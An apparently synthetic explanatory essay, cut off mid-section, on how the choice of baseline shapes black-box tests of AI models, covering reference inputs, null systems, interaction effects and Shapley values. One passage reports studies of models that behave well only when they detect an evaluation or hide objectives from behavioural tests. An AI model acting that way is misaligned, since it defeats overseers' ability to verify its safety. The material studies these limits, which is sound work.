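# How the choice of baseline shapes what black-box tests find in AI systems

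## What a baseline is and why black-box findings depend on it

A black-box test of an AI system uses only the system's inputs and outputs, not its weights (the numbers that training leaves in a model) or its internal activity. The tester changes the inputs, looks at the outputs, and draws a conclusion about how the system works inside, such as that a hiring model relies on applicants' names or that one chatbot is more cautious than another. Any such conclusion depends on what the outputs are compared with, which is called the baseline. Two careful testers who choose different baselines can reach opposite conclusions about the same system.

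Outsiders mostly use black-box tests because they have no choice. Companies sell access to their language models but often don't release the training data or the code. According to *AI Behavioral Science* (2026), a research agenda for studying AI with the methods of the social sciences, behavior is all that anyone can observe in such systems. Psychologists have long faced a similar limit, since nobody can yet tell what a person has decided by examining their brain.

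### From an output to a claim about the inside

*Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023), which describes a software library for explaining what models do, uses a prompt that introduces Dave, a lawyer in Palm Coast, Florida, and breaks off at "His personal interests include". Suppose a model continues with "golf", and a tester wants to know whether Dave's profession affected that answer. The tester replaces "lawyer" with "doctor", runs the model again, and sees that "golf" has become less likely. This shows that the model responds differently to "lawyer" and "doctor" in this sentence, which is a narrower finding than that it uses Dave's profession. Replacing "lawyer" with "attorney" might have changed nothing, while "caddie" might have changed the likelihood of "golf" a great deal.

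The tester also has to decide what to measure. The answer alone is a coarse measure, because an edit can move a model most of the way toward a different answer without changing the one it gives. Many models also choose their words partly at random, so one response is only one sample of what the model might say. *AI Behavioral Science* therefore recommends that researchers report the whole distribution of responses and the number of samples behind it.

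A probability gives more detail than an answer alone, but equal changes in probability do not always reflect equal changes in the model. Testers who have access to probabilities often convert them to log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the answer. Log-odds are 0 at a probability of 50 percent, about 2 at 88 percent and about −2 at 12 percent, and they have no floor or ceiling. This scale suits language models because they compute a score, called a logit, for every possible next word and then turn the scores into probabilities. Adding 2 to one word's logit, with the others unchanged, always adds 2 to that word's log-odds. As Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, the gain in probability can be 1 percentage point or 40, depending on where the word started. A word at 50 percent goes to 88, while a word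 at 0.16 percent goes to about 1.2. A tester who looked only at probabilities could easily call the same change in logit decisive in one prompt and negligible in another. When their measures disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda put most trust in the difference between two answers' logits, which is the log-odds of one answer against the other.

The tester then claims to have found structure inside the system, which in the simplest case is dependence on an input. In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020) put two trained agents into a T-shaped maze with a reward pill at one end. In the ordinary mazes, the type of floor, grass or sand, always matched the pill's position, and both agents found the pill about 99 percent of the time. When the researchers placed the pill without regard to the floor, Agent B still reached it more than 99 percent of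 the time. Agent A reached it about half the time, no better than chance, because it had been following the floor. The researchers could not have discovered this difference by watching the agents only in the ordinary mazes.

Structure can also be an interaction, where two inputs together have an effect that differs from the sum of their separate effects. For example, a spam filter might allow the word "free" and allow unknown senders, but block an unknown sender who writes "free". A tester may also be looking for internal states, such as memory. An agent can hold what it needs to remember internally or store it in its surroundings, for instance in where it stands. Déletang and colleagues distinguish the two by interfering with the surroundings halfway through a run, which causes an agent that relies on external storage to make mistakes. Finally, the claim may be about a trait that distinguishes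 one model from others, such as a chatbot's tendency to give away more money than other chatbots in a sharing game.

### Two switches and one lamp

A lamp with two switches in series is a simple system in which the baseline changes the finding. The lamp lights only when both switches are on. A tester who cannot see the wiring flips one switch at a time to find out which ones matter.

| Starting position | Flip switch A only | Flip switch B only | Natural conclusion |
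|---|---|---|---|
| Both off, lamp dark | Stays dark | Stays dark | Neither switch matters |
| Both on, lamp lit | Goes dark | Goes dark | Each switch is decisive |
| A on, B off, lamp dark | Stays dark | Lights up | Only B matters |
| A off, B on, lamp dark | Lights up | Stays dark | Only A matters |

These are all the conclusions the tester could reach, and the same wiring produced them all. Every observation in the table is correct. The tester goes wrong by leaving the starting position out of the report and writing "switch A does nothing" when the evidence supports only "switch A does nothing while B is off".

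Leaving out the starting position can also make different systems look alike. If the switches are wired in parallel, so that either one can light the lamp, the pattern reverses. Flipping one switch now changes the lamp if both start off, but not if both start on. The statement "each switch changes the lamp by itself" is therefore true of both wirings, given the right starting position.

Heimersheim and Nanda show that tests that look inside a network also depend on a baseline. They discuss activation patching, in which a researcher copies internal activity from one run of a model into another and watches the output. A component may respond only when two others, A and B, both carry the right signal. If the researcher starts from a run on a corrupted prompt, restoring A or B alone has no effect because the other is still wrong. If the researcher starts from the clean run, corrupting either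 one breaks the behavior. For a component that needs only one of the two signals, restoring either one recovers the behavior, and corrupting either one alone has no effect.

Trying every combination of two switches takes only four observations. But a prompt of thirty words, each of which the tester may keep or delete, has more than a billion versions, and replacing words with other words adds many more. Testers of real systems can make only a small fraction of the possible comparisons, so they have to choose where to start.

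### Four kinds of baseline

The lamp's starting position corresponds to a reference input, which is the input from which the tester measures changes or takes values to replace the parts they remove. In the Captum example, the reference values for Dave are Sarah, Seattle, Washington, doctor and "Her". Many methods give each part of the input, such as a word or pixel, a share of the credit for the model's output. Most of them divide up the difference f(x) − f(x′), where f is the model's output, x is the actual input and x′ is the reference input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, notes that they all need a reference point, whether or not the user knows they have picked one.

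A control edit is a change to a prompt that should not matter. Testers use it to estimate how much the output would have moved without the change they are studying. Suppose that swapping the name on a résumé flips a model's hiring decision in 8 percent of cases, and changing the font or the order of the headings flips it in 7 percent. Most of the apparent bias may then be ordinary instability, which is common in language models. *AI Behavioral Science* lists wording, order, language and framing among the things that shift their outputs. An edit can also change more than the tester intended. The same paper cites work by Gui and Toubia, who found that a language model told of a product's high price also infers that competitors charge high prices, so a researcher who meant to vary only one price has also varied what the model assumes about the others.

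Sometimes testers need to know what score a system would get without having the property at all, so they compare against a null system, one known to lack it. In *One Perturbation Is Not Enough*, Khanbayov, Sohail and colleagues (2026) showed three vision-language models, which take in images or video along with text, a clip of a droplet falling past a ruler. They relabeled the ruler to give the true scale, half of it or double, in equal shares, and asked the models to report the scale. A system that ignores the ruler can be right a third of the time by always giving the same answer, so a score of 30 percent, which might look like a weak ability to read rulers, would be no evidence of that ability. The three models scored at or near zero because each kept giving a few round numbers that matched none of the labels. The researchers also compared each model with a second null system, the same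 model instructed to ignore the video, and could not tell the two apart for any of the three.

A reference model is a second AI model that the tester compares with the model being tested, to learn whether a behavior is specific to that model or common among models of its kind. Agent A in the maze looks defective compared with agent B, which Déletang and colleagues had trained on every combination of floor and pill position. Agent A would probably look normal compared with another agent that was also trained only on mazes where the floor indicated the pill's position.

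A single experiment can use several of these baselines. Khanbayov and colleagues first compare each relabeled clip with the original, which is a reference input, and then compare the resulting score with a blind system's score. Changing either baseline can change the experiment's conclusion.

### Subtraction in brain imaging

Brain researchers ran into this problem decades ago. A functional MRI scanner tracks changes in blood oxygenation, and the brain is never idle, so researchers isolate the activity that belongs to a task by scanning people during that task and during a simpler one, then subtracting the second scan from the first. In 1999 Binder, Frost and colleagues, in *Conceptual Processing during the Conscious Resting State*, scanned 30 people who lay still with their eyes closed, listened for high tones in a sequence, or listened to animal names and picked out animals that live in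 the United States and that people use. When the researchers subtracted the tone task from the animal task, they found a network, mostly in the left hemisphere, that they linked to retrieving meanings. When they subtracted rest instead, that network almost vanished, because it was about as active at rest as during the animal task. People keep thinking while they rest in a scanner, and in a pilot study 14 participants reported stray thoughts at the end of 63 percent of rest periods on average, compared with 11 percent of tone periods. Surgeons now use such language maps to plan operations, and a consensus statement by Voets, Ashtari and colleagues (2025), *Consensus recommendations for clinical functional MRI applied to language mapping*, warns that the place and extent of the activity depend as much on the control condition as on the language task.

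### Relative is not the same as arbitrary

Many results are relative to a baseline without being arbitrary. A result is relative if another baseline would have given a different result, and arbitrary if nothing about the question favors the baseline the tester chose. Binder and colleagues' map is relative but not arbitrary. Someone looking for the regions that retrieve meanings has a good reason to prefer the tone task to rest as a baseline, because people retrieve meanings while resting.

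The same holds for explanations of AI models. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) takes a model's prediction for one older man and explains it twice, against the general population and against other older men. The explanations differ because the first concerns what separates him from people in general and the second what separates him from his peers. To test which explanation better answers the question about peers, the paper masks the man's features in order of their supposed importance, replacing them with the average values for older men, and measures how the prediction changes. For that question, explanations whose baseline came from a group of similar people did substantially better than those that used everyone.

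*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) changed the baseline for a neural network, without changing the network or the method, and got a different account of which variables matter. The two accounts answer different questions, and the paper says that "Neither picture is wrong". It also warns that an "important" variable may just be the one whose value lies furthest from the baseline.

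An arbitrary baseline can also be harmless. In a brain-imaging study of how people learn to match names to faces, *Medial temporal lobe activation during encoding and retrieval of novel face-name pairs*, the researchers called their choice of baseline "somewhat arbitrary". But they drew their conclusions by comparing the other conditions directly with one another. If A and B are the activity in two conditions and R is the activity in the baseline, then (A − R) − (B − R) = A − B, so R cancels. The researchers also got the same results when they repeated the analysis with a different baseline.

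Problems arise when a result depends on the baseline and the question doesn't specify one. In *A New Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging Localizer for Preoperative Language Mapping*, Elin, Malyutina and colleagues (2022) had 18 volunteers read sentences aloud and supply the missing last word. They subtracted the brain activity from reading either a repeated syllable or made-up words. Both baselines remove activity due to seeing and speaking, and both made sense in theory. Subtracting the made-up words revealed more extensive and more reliable activity, but the researchers thought the syllables were more practical for patients. A tester who asks whether "lawyer" mattered in the sentence about Dave faces a similar choice. "Doctor", "teacher" and a blank space are all defensible replacements. If they give different results, "does the model use the profession?" has no single answer until the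 tester specifies what the profession is compared with.

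## Deciding which changes can reveal what the system uses

Before choosing a replacement for "lawyer", a tester has to decide which parts of the input to change. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, warn that auditors pick their inputs by rules of thumb, and that these choices bias the results. A change is also useless for telling two systems apart if both would respond to it in the same way, however often the tester repeats it.

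### Equal behavior from different mechanisms

Two systems can even respond in the same way to every possible change. A machine that multiplies a number by 2 and then by 3 gives the same results as one that multiplies it by 1 and then by 6, so nobody can tell them apart from inputs and outputs alone. A neural network has many more numbers that can offset each other, so it has many more ways to produce the same outputs. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) describes a random walk through the possible weights of a two-layer network, in which the weights and the hidden layer's activity changed continuously while the output stayed the same.

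Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, studied networks small enough that a person can see all of their behavior at once. Each network takes the position of a pixel and returns its color, so the finished picture shows the output for every possible input. One network, produced by an open-ended evolutionary search called Picbreeder, draws a skull. The researchers used conventional training to produce a second network that draws the same skull. The first network builds the picture from largely separate, reusable parts, while the second uses disconnected fragments that interfere with one another. Testing every input would not reveal this difference, because both networks produce the same outputs.

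He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, proved a general version for recurrent networks, in which signals can travel in loops. For every such network, and for any delay between input and output that the tester chooses, some network without loops gives the same outputs with the same probabilities. In one such pair that they built, no number of input-output trials at the chosen delay can distinguish the two networks, but recording a single internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 on which is which after about 17 trials.

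The same researchers worked out the minimum number of trials a test needs when it can succeed. The number depends on D, the average evidence per trial that separates the real mechanism from the most similar mechanism that would make the tester's claim false. D is calculated for the best available mix of trials. If D is zero, the tester can never establish the claim. Otherwise, the tester needs at least ln(1/α)/D trials on average, where α is the accepted risk of error. With a 5 percent risk and D = 0.01, that is about 300 trials.

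Language models can also use different mechanisms for the same task when nobody designed them to behave alike. Among ten training runs of one model that differed only in their random seed, He and colleagues found two that did the same task with 99 and 97 percent accuracy. A single attention head (a component that moves information between words) was enough to carry the answer in the first, while the second needed five. But similar accuracy is a much looser match than identical outputs, and a finer test of behavior might well distinguish these two models.

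When a tester has only a finite list of prompts, more systems can look the same, because they need to agree only on that list. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) treats a passed test as narrowing the possibilities to a set of hypotheses about the model that predict the same test behavior, without showing which is correct. Santos-Grueiro demonstrated this by fine-tuning a small language model to comply when the prompt openly signaled an evaluation and to behave differently when the prompt only implied one. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) apply the point to regulation in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. They think behavior can show that a model has a capability but not that it lacks a hidden objective, because a model that hides its objective during the test produces the same results as a model without one. In *Fundamental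 Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) proves that black-box tests can badly misjudge risk when the inputs that trigger bad behavior are rare in testing but common in use.

According to *Measuring Human Behavior Through Controlled Perturbations* (2026), even infinite data cannot identify a system if the experimenter's changes never bring out the differences between the candidate models. Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result in *SIFT* for the reasoning that language models write out before they answer. This reasoning may produce the answer, or it may have no effect on it. If the model would respond identically in both cases to every edit the tester can make, no detector that relies on those responses can tell the cases apart, though a new kind of edit might reveal the difference.

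### What an assumption can buy

Behavior can reveal how a system works once the tester assumes something about what could be inside it. Suppose a system gives the correct sum for every pair in a large random sample of pairs of ten-digit numbers. It could be calculating the sums or looking them up in a table, but a table of all such sums would need about 10²⁰ entries. A tester who can assume that the system fits on an ordinary hard drive can rule out the table.

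Some assumptions about an AI still allow more than one explanation of its behaviour. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that an AI picks the best action according to an internal model of the world, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the setting where people observe it. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure also matters. They give two internal models that fit all the observations equally well. In both, treatment 0 succeeds for 40 percent of patients and treatment 1 for 60 percent, with the same breakdown by blood pressure.

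The AI then meets patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at the better level. Under the first internal model, treatment 0 succeeds for 20 percent of these patients and treatment 1 for 80 percent. Under the second model, treatment 0 succeeds for 80 percent and treatment 1 for 40 percent. The AI would therefore choose treatment 1 if it has the first model and treatment 0 if it has the second, but an observer can't tell from its earlier choices which model it has.

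Testers can learn more if they know what an agent is trying to achieve and can assume it does so well. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two treatments. Suppose one treatment always brings a benefit worth 40 points, and the other brings a larger benefit but sometimes fails. The tester varies the larger benefit and finds that the agent switches treatments when that benefit reaches 50 points. At that point the two treatments must be worth the same to the agent, so it is acting as if the second one works 80 percent of the time (0.8 × 50 = 40).

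Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, extended this to any agent competent enough at goals with several steps. Their method repeatedly gives the agent a choice between two goals and uses its choices to estimate the probabilities of events in the agent's environment. These estimates get more accurate as the agent masters longer goals. For a perfect agent and goals of up to 51 steps, the method estimates a probability of 50 percent to within 10 percentage points. But the researchers proved that if an agent pursues only immediate outcomes, its choices alone put no useful limit on these probabilities.

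### From responses to exponents

Khanbayov and colleagues, whose droplet videos came up earlier, want to know which inputs a system's output depends on and how strongly. They assume the shape of that dependence and don't try to identify the mechanism behind it.

In their setting, a system takes in n positive numbers, v₁ to vₙ, and reports one positive number. The tester multiplies the inputs by chosen factors, then divides the new report by the old one to get the response ratio, r. The assumption is that the report is a product of powers of the inputs:

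report = κ · v₁^θ₁ · v₂^θ₂ · … · vₙ^θₙ

Here κ is a constant, and each exponent θ measures how strongly the report depends on one input. Doubling an input doubles the report if the exponent is 1, quadruples it if the exponent is 2, halves it if the exponent is −1, and leaves it unchanged if the exponent is 0, which means the system doesn't use that input.

If the tester multiplies the inputs by a₁ to aₙ, the constant and the original inputs cancel out of the ratio. In logarithms, what remains is

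log r = θ₁ log a₁ + θ₂ log a₂ + … + θₙ log aₙ

The tester chose the factors and observed r, so only the exponents are unknown, and each change supplies one linear equation for them. In *One Perturbation Is Not Enough*, Khanbayov and colleagues stack the logarithms of the factors into a design matrix, with a row for each change and a column for each input. With n inputs, the test results determine all the exponents if and only if the matrix has rank n, meaning that n of its rows are linearly independent. A single change therefore cannot determine the exponents of two or more inputs.

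When the rank is too low, the tester can also use the matrix to see what remains uncertain. Two systems give identical results whenever the difference between their exponents lies in the kernel of the matrix, the set of combinations that every row turns into zero. The tester may still be able to find a single exponent, even if the others remain unknown, if some weighted sum of the rows isolates that input.

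Making a change larger may make the response easier to distinguish from noise, but it does not give the tester another equation. Multiplying an input by 100 instead of 2 gives the same equation with both sides about 6.6 times as large.

### When the starting point drops out

Response ratios are hard to interpret without the assumption that the report is a product of powers of the inputs. Khanbayov and colleagues prove that if the report has this form, the ratio for every change is the same from every starting input, and that otherwise at least some ratios depend on the starting input.

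Suppose a system reports the sum of two inputs. If both inputs are 1, doubling the first raises the sum from 2 to 3, a ratio of 1.5. If the inputs are 9 and 1, doubling the first raises the sum from 10 to 19, a ratio of 1.9. The average of such ratios over a set of test items therefore depends on the items as well as on the system.

The proof uses logarithms again. On a log scale, multiplying an input by a fixed factor moves it a fixed distance, so the condition requires that a given move always shift the log of the report by the same amount, wherever the move starts. Two moves in a row must then shift the log of the report by the sum of their separate shifts. Apart from pathological functions that no computer could produce, only linear functions behave this way, and undoing the logarithms turns a linear function into a product of powers.

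For systems in this family, the choice of reference input does not affect response ratios. The lamp with two switches is outside the family, and there is no reason to expect a language model to be inside it. A tester can check by making the same change from several starting inputs, or by making it in two sizes and comparing the exponents they imply. A clear disagreement rules out the assumption that the system belongs to the family, but agreement on a few inputs does not prove that the assumption holds for all of them. Even with every exponent correct, the tester would not know the mechanism, because a system that multiplies its inputs has the same exponents as one that adds their logarithms and converts the result back.

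### Three changes to a falling droplet

The video task asks for the droplet's speed, which depends on three inputs:

speed = pixels moved per frame × millimeters per pixel × frames per second

The first input comes from the droplet's movement on screen, the second from the ruler in the picture, and the third from the prompt. A system that measures the speed properly has an exponent of 1 for each input.

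Khanbayov and colleagues use three changes. Relabeling the ruler by a factor α should multiply the reported speed by α. Resizing the whole frame by a factor s should leave the speed unchanged, because it multiplies the movement in pixels per frame by s but divides the millimeters per pixel by s, since the ruler is resized too and keeps its labels. Restating the frame rate by a factor β should multiply the speed by β, since a higher frame rate means that the same movement took less time. An earlier version of the protocol used 1/β for this last factor and would have counted correct responses as errors.

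The table gives the factor by which each change multiplies the report of four possible systems, when every change is a doubling.

| System | Exponents | Ruler labels doubled | Frame size doubled | Stated frame rate doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measures the speed | 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Follows the droplet but ignores the ruler | 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Ignores only the stated frame rate | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
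| Always reports the same speed | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A tester who makes only one change can't distinguish systems that have the same number in that change's column. If they only relabel the ruler and the reported speed stays the same, they can conclude, within this family, that the system ignores the ruler. But they can't tell whether it follows the droplet or always reports the same speed. Resizing alone is worse, because it can't distinguish a system that measures properly from one that doesn't use the video at all. Restating the frame rate alone can't distinguish a system that measures properly from one that ignores the ruler.

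Relabeling and resizing together separate the effects of the droplet and the ruler, but they can't distinguish a proper measurer from a system that ignores the frame rate. With all three changes, every set of exponents produces a different pattern, including those in the table. Relabeling gives θ₂, resizing gives θ₁ − θ₂, and restating the frame rate gives θ₃. Adding the first two results gives θ₁.

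### The best score without seeing the scale

The researchers counted a model's report of the ruler's scale as correct if it was within 10 percent of the spacing that the labels implied. A system that ignores the ruler can score at most one third, which it can reach by always giving the same well-chosen answer. Unlike the exponents, this bound does not depend on any assumption about products of powers.

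The derivation starts with the correct answers. The marks on the ruler were a sixteenth of an inch apart, or 1.5875 millimeters. The items were in three equal groups: the first showed that spacing, the second half of it and the third double. With the 10 percent margin, the correct answers run from 1.43 to 1.75 millimeters in the first group, from 0.71 to 0.87 in the second and from 2.86 to 3.49 in the third. These ranges do not overlap, so no single number is correct in more than one group.

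A blind system's answers cannot depend on which group an item belongs to, so any number it gives is correct for at most a third of the items. Varying its answers at random does not help, because averaging scores of at most a third cannot give more than a third. If the groups were unequal, the limit would be the largest group's share of the items.

The argument holds only if the ranges don't overlap and the rest of the input doesn't reveal which group a clip belongs to. If the ranges overlapped, one answer could be correct in two groups. If all the doubled labels appeared in darker clips, a system could beat the bound by noticing the lighting. The bound also applies only to a score computed over all the groups, and it rises to one half if the unaltered ruler is left out.

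A model's true success rate has to be well above one third for the test to reliably detect the difference. With 243 independent answers, the rate would have to be about 41 percent for an 80 percent chance of detection. The answers are not independent, because nine come from each clip, and the researchers estimate that the rate needed could be 47 to 51 percent.

### What the three models did

Khanbayov and colleagues tested two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used 27 clips, each with three versions of the ruler and three wordings of the prompt, for 243 questions per model. Both Qwen models got 0 of 243 scale readings right, and Gemini got 1 of 240 (the researchers could not parse three of its answers). Qwen3-VL answered 1 millimeter every time and Gemini almost every time, while Qwen2.5-VL mostly answered 0.5.

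The researchers also told the models to ignore the video and report a speed of 1.5 meters per second and the ruler's true, unaltered scale. All three models obeyed in all 81 cases and scored 27 out of 81, because the number they had been given was correct for the unaltered ruler. Models that ignored the video on purpose did much better than models that were trying to read it. This gap does not show which models were reading the ruler, since giving a fixed answer explains both scores.

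The reported speeds are where the theorem runs into trouble. When the researchers halved the ruler's labels, Qwen2.5-VL's reported speed should have halved, and on average it was multiplied by 0.794. When they doubled the labels, it should have doubled, and it was multiplied by 0.808. The exponent for the ruler is the log of the response ratio divided by the log of the change:

- log 0.794 / log 0.5 = +0.33
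- log 0.808 / log 2 = −0.31

No single exponent fits both, so Qwen2.5-VL's reports are not a product of powers of the inputs, and the theorem does not apply to it. The researchers had run all three changes on this model, which gives the design matrix full rank, but still could not recover its exponents. They interpret the results as an almost constant answer that drifts slightly between conditions. This is consistent with the effect of resizing, which multiplied the reported speed by 0.911 and 0.808 when it should have left the speed unchanged.

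Qwen2.5-VL responded to the stated frame rate, but the measured size of the response depends on whether the mean or the median is used. When the stated rate doubled, the mean response ratio was 4.57 and the median was 1.25, compared with a correct value of 2. When the stated rate was half the true rate, the mean was 0.68 and the median was 0.26, compared with a correct value of 0.5.

For each of the other two models, the same arithmetic gives two ruler exponents of opposite sign, roughly −0.7 and +0.7 for Gemini and −0.1 and +0.1 for Qwen3-VL. Gemini's ratios varied so much between items that its averages mean little. The researchers did not restate the frame rate for either model, so its role in the models' answers is unknown.

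The models may fail because they can't read a ruler in a video. To check, the researchers gave them the scale as text and repeated the relabeling and resizing. A model that could do the conversion should then have scaled its speed with the stated value and ignored the resizing. No model did both. Qwen3-VL came closest, with a median response of exactly 2 to a doubled scale, but its median response to resizing was 1.51 instead of 1. Ruler reading is therefore not the whole problem, though the unfamiliar mix of text and video may have caused some of the failure. Because no model has passed this test yet, nobody has shown that the test can identify a model that measures speed properly.

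The data are also limited. The researchers recorded five sessions and excluded two, one because a calibration clip was corrupted and one because they could not establish where it came from. They lost another session along with the computer system that held it, and left one more out of the model tests because most of its speed measurements were unreliable. All 27 clips come from the one remaining session, so the results cover only one ruler, one camera setup and one kind of event.

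The researchers had also misread that ruler. They first took its marks to be 1 millimeter apart, and noticed the mistake because their measured speeds differed from what gravity predicts by an average of 40 percent. With the correct spacing, the average error fell to 6.7 percent. Under the old reading, Qwen3-VL, which always answered 1 millimeter, would have been marked correct for every unaltered ruler and scored exactly one third instead of zero.

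## How the reference input changes which effects and interactions appear

In most systems, as with the lamp but unlike a product of powers, the same change has different results from different starting points. A tester can calculate exactly which findings will change with the reference input, and by how much. The calculation comes from game theory, where the economist John Harsanyi used it in 1963 to study bargaining among several parties.

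### Splitting a change into effects

Suppose a system f has several inputs, each with an actual value and a reference value. For any set of inputs T, let f(T) be the output when the inputs in T have their actual values and the rest have their reference values. The output for the reference input is then f(∅), where ∅ is the empty set.

The effect of a single input a is the change in output when only a takes its actual value:

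m(a) = f(a) − f(∅)

The interaction of two inputs is their joint change minus their separate effects:

m(ab) = [f(ab) − f(∅)] − m(a) − m(b) = f(ab) − f(a) − f(b) + f(∅)

For three inputs, the tester subtracts the three separate effects and the three pairwise interactions from the joint change. The same pattern works for a set S of any size:

m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · f(T), summed over every set T within S, including ∅ and S itself

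Here |S| is the number of inputs in S. The formula adds f(T) if T leaves out an even number of the inputs in S and subtracts it if T leaves out an odd number, which is called inclusion-exclusion. Mathematicians call m(S) the Möbius transform, and game theorists call it the Harsanyi dividend. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the pure contribution of S, the part that no smaller group within S accounts for.

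The effects within S always add up to the total change, f(S) − f(∅), because each m(S) is defined as the part of that change that the effects of smaller sets within S leave unexplained. This is true for every system and every reference input, so effects that add up correctly are no evidence that the tester chose a good reference.

In the function f = 2a + 3bc, each input is 1 when on and 0 when off. Starting with all inputs off, turning on a adds 2, turning on b or c alone adds nothing, and turning on b and c together adds 3, which is their interaction effect. These effects add up to 5.

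Now suppose the tester starts with everything on. Switching off a lowers the output by 2, and switching off b alone or c alone lowers it by 3. These losses add up to 8, but switching everything off lowers the output by only 5, because the sum counts the loss of 3bc twice. The interaction, which is again 3, corrects for this.

The tester who started with everything off would rank *a* first and might report that *b* does nothing. The tester who started with everything on would rank *b* and *c* above *a*. A tester who averages over all settings would find that turning on *b* adds 1.5 on average, because it adds 3 when *c* is on and nothing when *c* is off.

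| Setting of the other inputs | Turning on a adds | Turning on b adds | Turning on c adds | Interaction of b and c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All off | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| All on | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Average over all settings | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

### The rule for changing the reference input

The effect of a is the same in every row of the table, but the effects of b and c vary. Interactions can change too. Suppose f = abc. If c is off, the output is 0 whatever happens to a and b, so a and b do not interact. If c is on, the output is ab, and a and b have an interaction of 1. The difference between these two interactions, 1, is the size of the three-way interaction of a, b and c.

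This is an instance of a general rule. Let S be a set of on/off inputs and j an input outside it. Measure every effect as the result of turning inputs on, so that the reference input decides only the setting of the others. Write m(S) for the effect of S when j is off, and m′(S) for its effect when j is on. For a single input a,

m′(a) − m(a) = [f(aj) − f(j)] − [f(a) − f(∅)] = m(aj)

The same thing happens with larger sets. Half of the terms in the formula for m(S ∪ j), the effect of S and j together, have j on, and they add up to m′(S). The other half have j off and add up to −m(S). Therefore

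m′(S) − m(S) = m(S ∪ j)

Changing the reference value of input j changes the effect of S by exactly the interaction of S with j. In the table, the effect of b rises from 0 to 3 when c is on because b and c have an interaction of 3. The effect of a never changes because a doesn't interact with any other input.

A tester who has the full list of effects from one reference input can calculate the list from any other by applying the rule to one input at a time, without running the system again. An effect is the same from every reference input only if no larger interaction includes all of its inputs. The interaction among all the inputs always has the same size because no other inputs remain to change it, but its sign can depend on whether the tester counts switching on or switching off.

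Some interactions also stay absent whatever the reference input. For example, a and b don't interact in 2a + 3bc under any choice of on/off settings, because no term contains both. *Constructive Approximation of High-Dimensional Functions with Small Efficient Dimension* (2024) gives a version of this result for continuous inputs. If a function can be written using only certain combinations of inputs and all the smaller combinations within them, then its effects from any reference input involve only those combinations.

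When inputs can take more than two values, their reference values also matter. The interaction of x and y in the function xy is (x − x′)(y − y′), where x′ and y′ are the reference values. If x is 3 and y is 4, the interaction is 12 when both reference values are 0, but 1 when x′ is 2 and y′ is 3. An effect is zero if any of the inputs involved equals its reference value (Owen, 2018, *Effective dimension of some weighted pre-Sobolev spaces with dominating mixed partial derivatives*). A tester who uses black as the reference color will therefore find that black pixels have no effect on an image classifier.

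Fumagalli and colleagues ran a film-review sentiment model on the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The score was 0.81 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.54 when all the words were absent. Adding "but" lowered the score when every other word was absent and raised it when every other word was present. The word had strong positive interactions with "bad" and with "enjoyable", which makes sense because readers take "but" as a sign to discount what came before.

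How much the reference input matters depends on how much the inputs interact. Owen reports that in one model for valuing mortgage securities, the separate effects of the inputs accounted for about 99.96 percent of the variance. Changing the reference would usually make little difference for such a model. But when Fumagalli and colleagues analyzed a model of California house prices, median income explained almost none of the variance by itself but a great deal once they included its interactions, especially with latitude and longitude.

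### One number for each input

Ten inputs have 1,023 effects, which is too many for most readers. Shapley values reduce them to one number per input. In *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement*, Mase, Owen and Seiler (2020) describe the calculation as building a team one member at a time. The tester moves the inputs from their reference values to their actual values in some order, records how much each move changes the output, and averages each input's changes over all possible orders.

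For 2a + 3bc, starting from all off, the Shapley values are 2 for a and 1.5 each for b and c. Input b adds nothing in the half of the orders where it comes before c, and 3 in the half where it comes after. The result is the same as giving each input its own effect plus an equal share of every interaction it takes part in:

Shapley value of i = Σ m(S) / |S|, summed over every set S that contains i

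The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proved that this is the only rule with four reasonable properties. The shares add up to the total, inputs that always contribute equally get equal shares, an input that never changes the output gets a share of zero, and when the outputs of two systems are added together, each input's share is the sum of its shares in the two systems.

Shapley values depend more on the reference input than the theorem suggests. The theorem determines how to divide the total once the tester has a value of f(T) for every set T, but those values depend partly on the reference input. If c is already on in the reference input and a and b are off, moving to all on gives b a Shapley value of 3 and c a value of 0. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) describes several competing versions that explain the same prediction and all have the four properties.

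Belahcen and Mussard (2026) also object to the equal shares. In *Aumann-SHAP*, they imagine a loan applicant who opens a checking account and clears a bad credit history. If the two changes interact, Shapley values split the gain from the interaction equally, even if clearing the history helps only once the account is open. They instead divide each change into small steps and track how the interaction builds up. For the function x²y, as both inputs go from 0 to 1, equal shares give each input 1/2, while their method approaches 2/3 for x and 1/3 for y as the steps get smaller. On German credit data, it changed the ranking of the inputs in 12.3 percent of cases. The method changes only how to divide an interaction, so its results depend on the two endpoints, as Shapley values do.

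### Three ways to leave an input out

A fixed reference value is only one way to define f(T). Suppose a model predicts whether a 20-year-old applicant will repay a loan, and the tester wants to keep the applicant's age and leave out their years of work experience.

With a **single reference**, the tester replaces the work experience with one chosen value, such as 10 years, and records the prediction.

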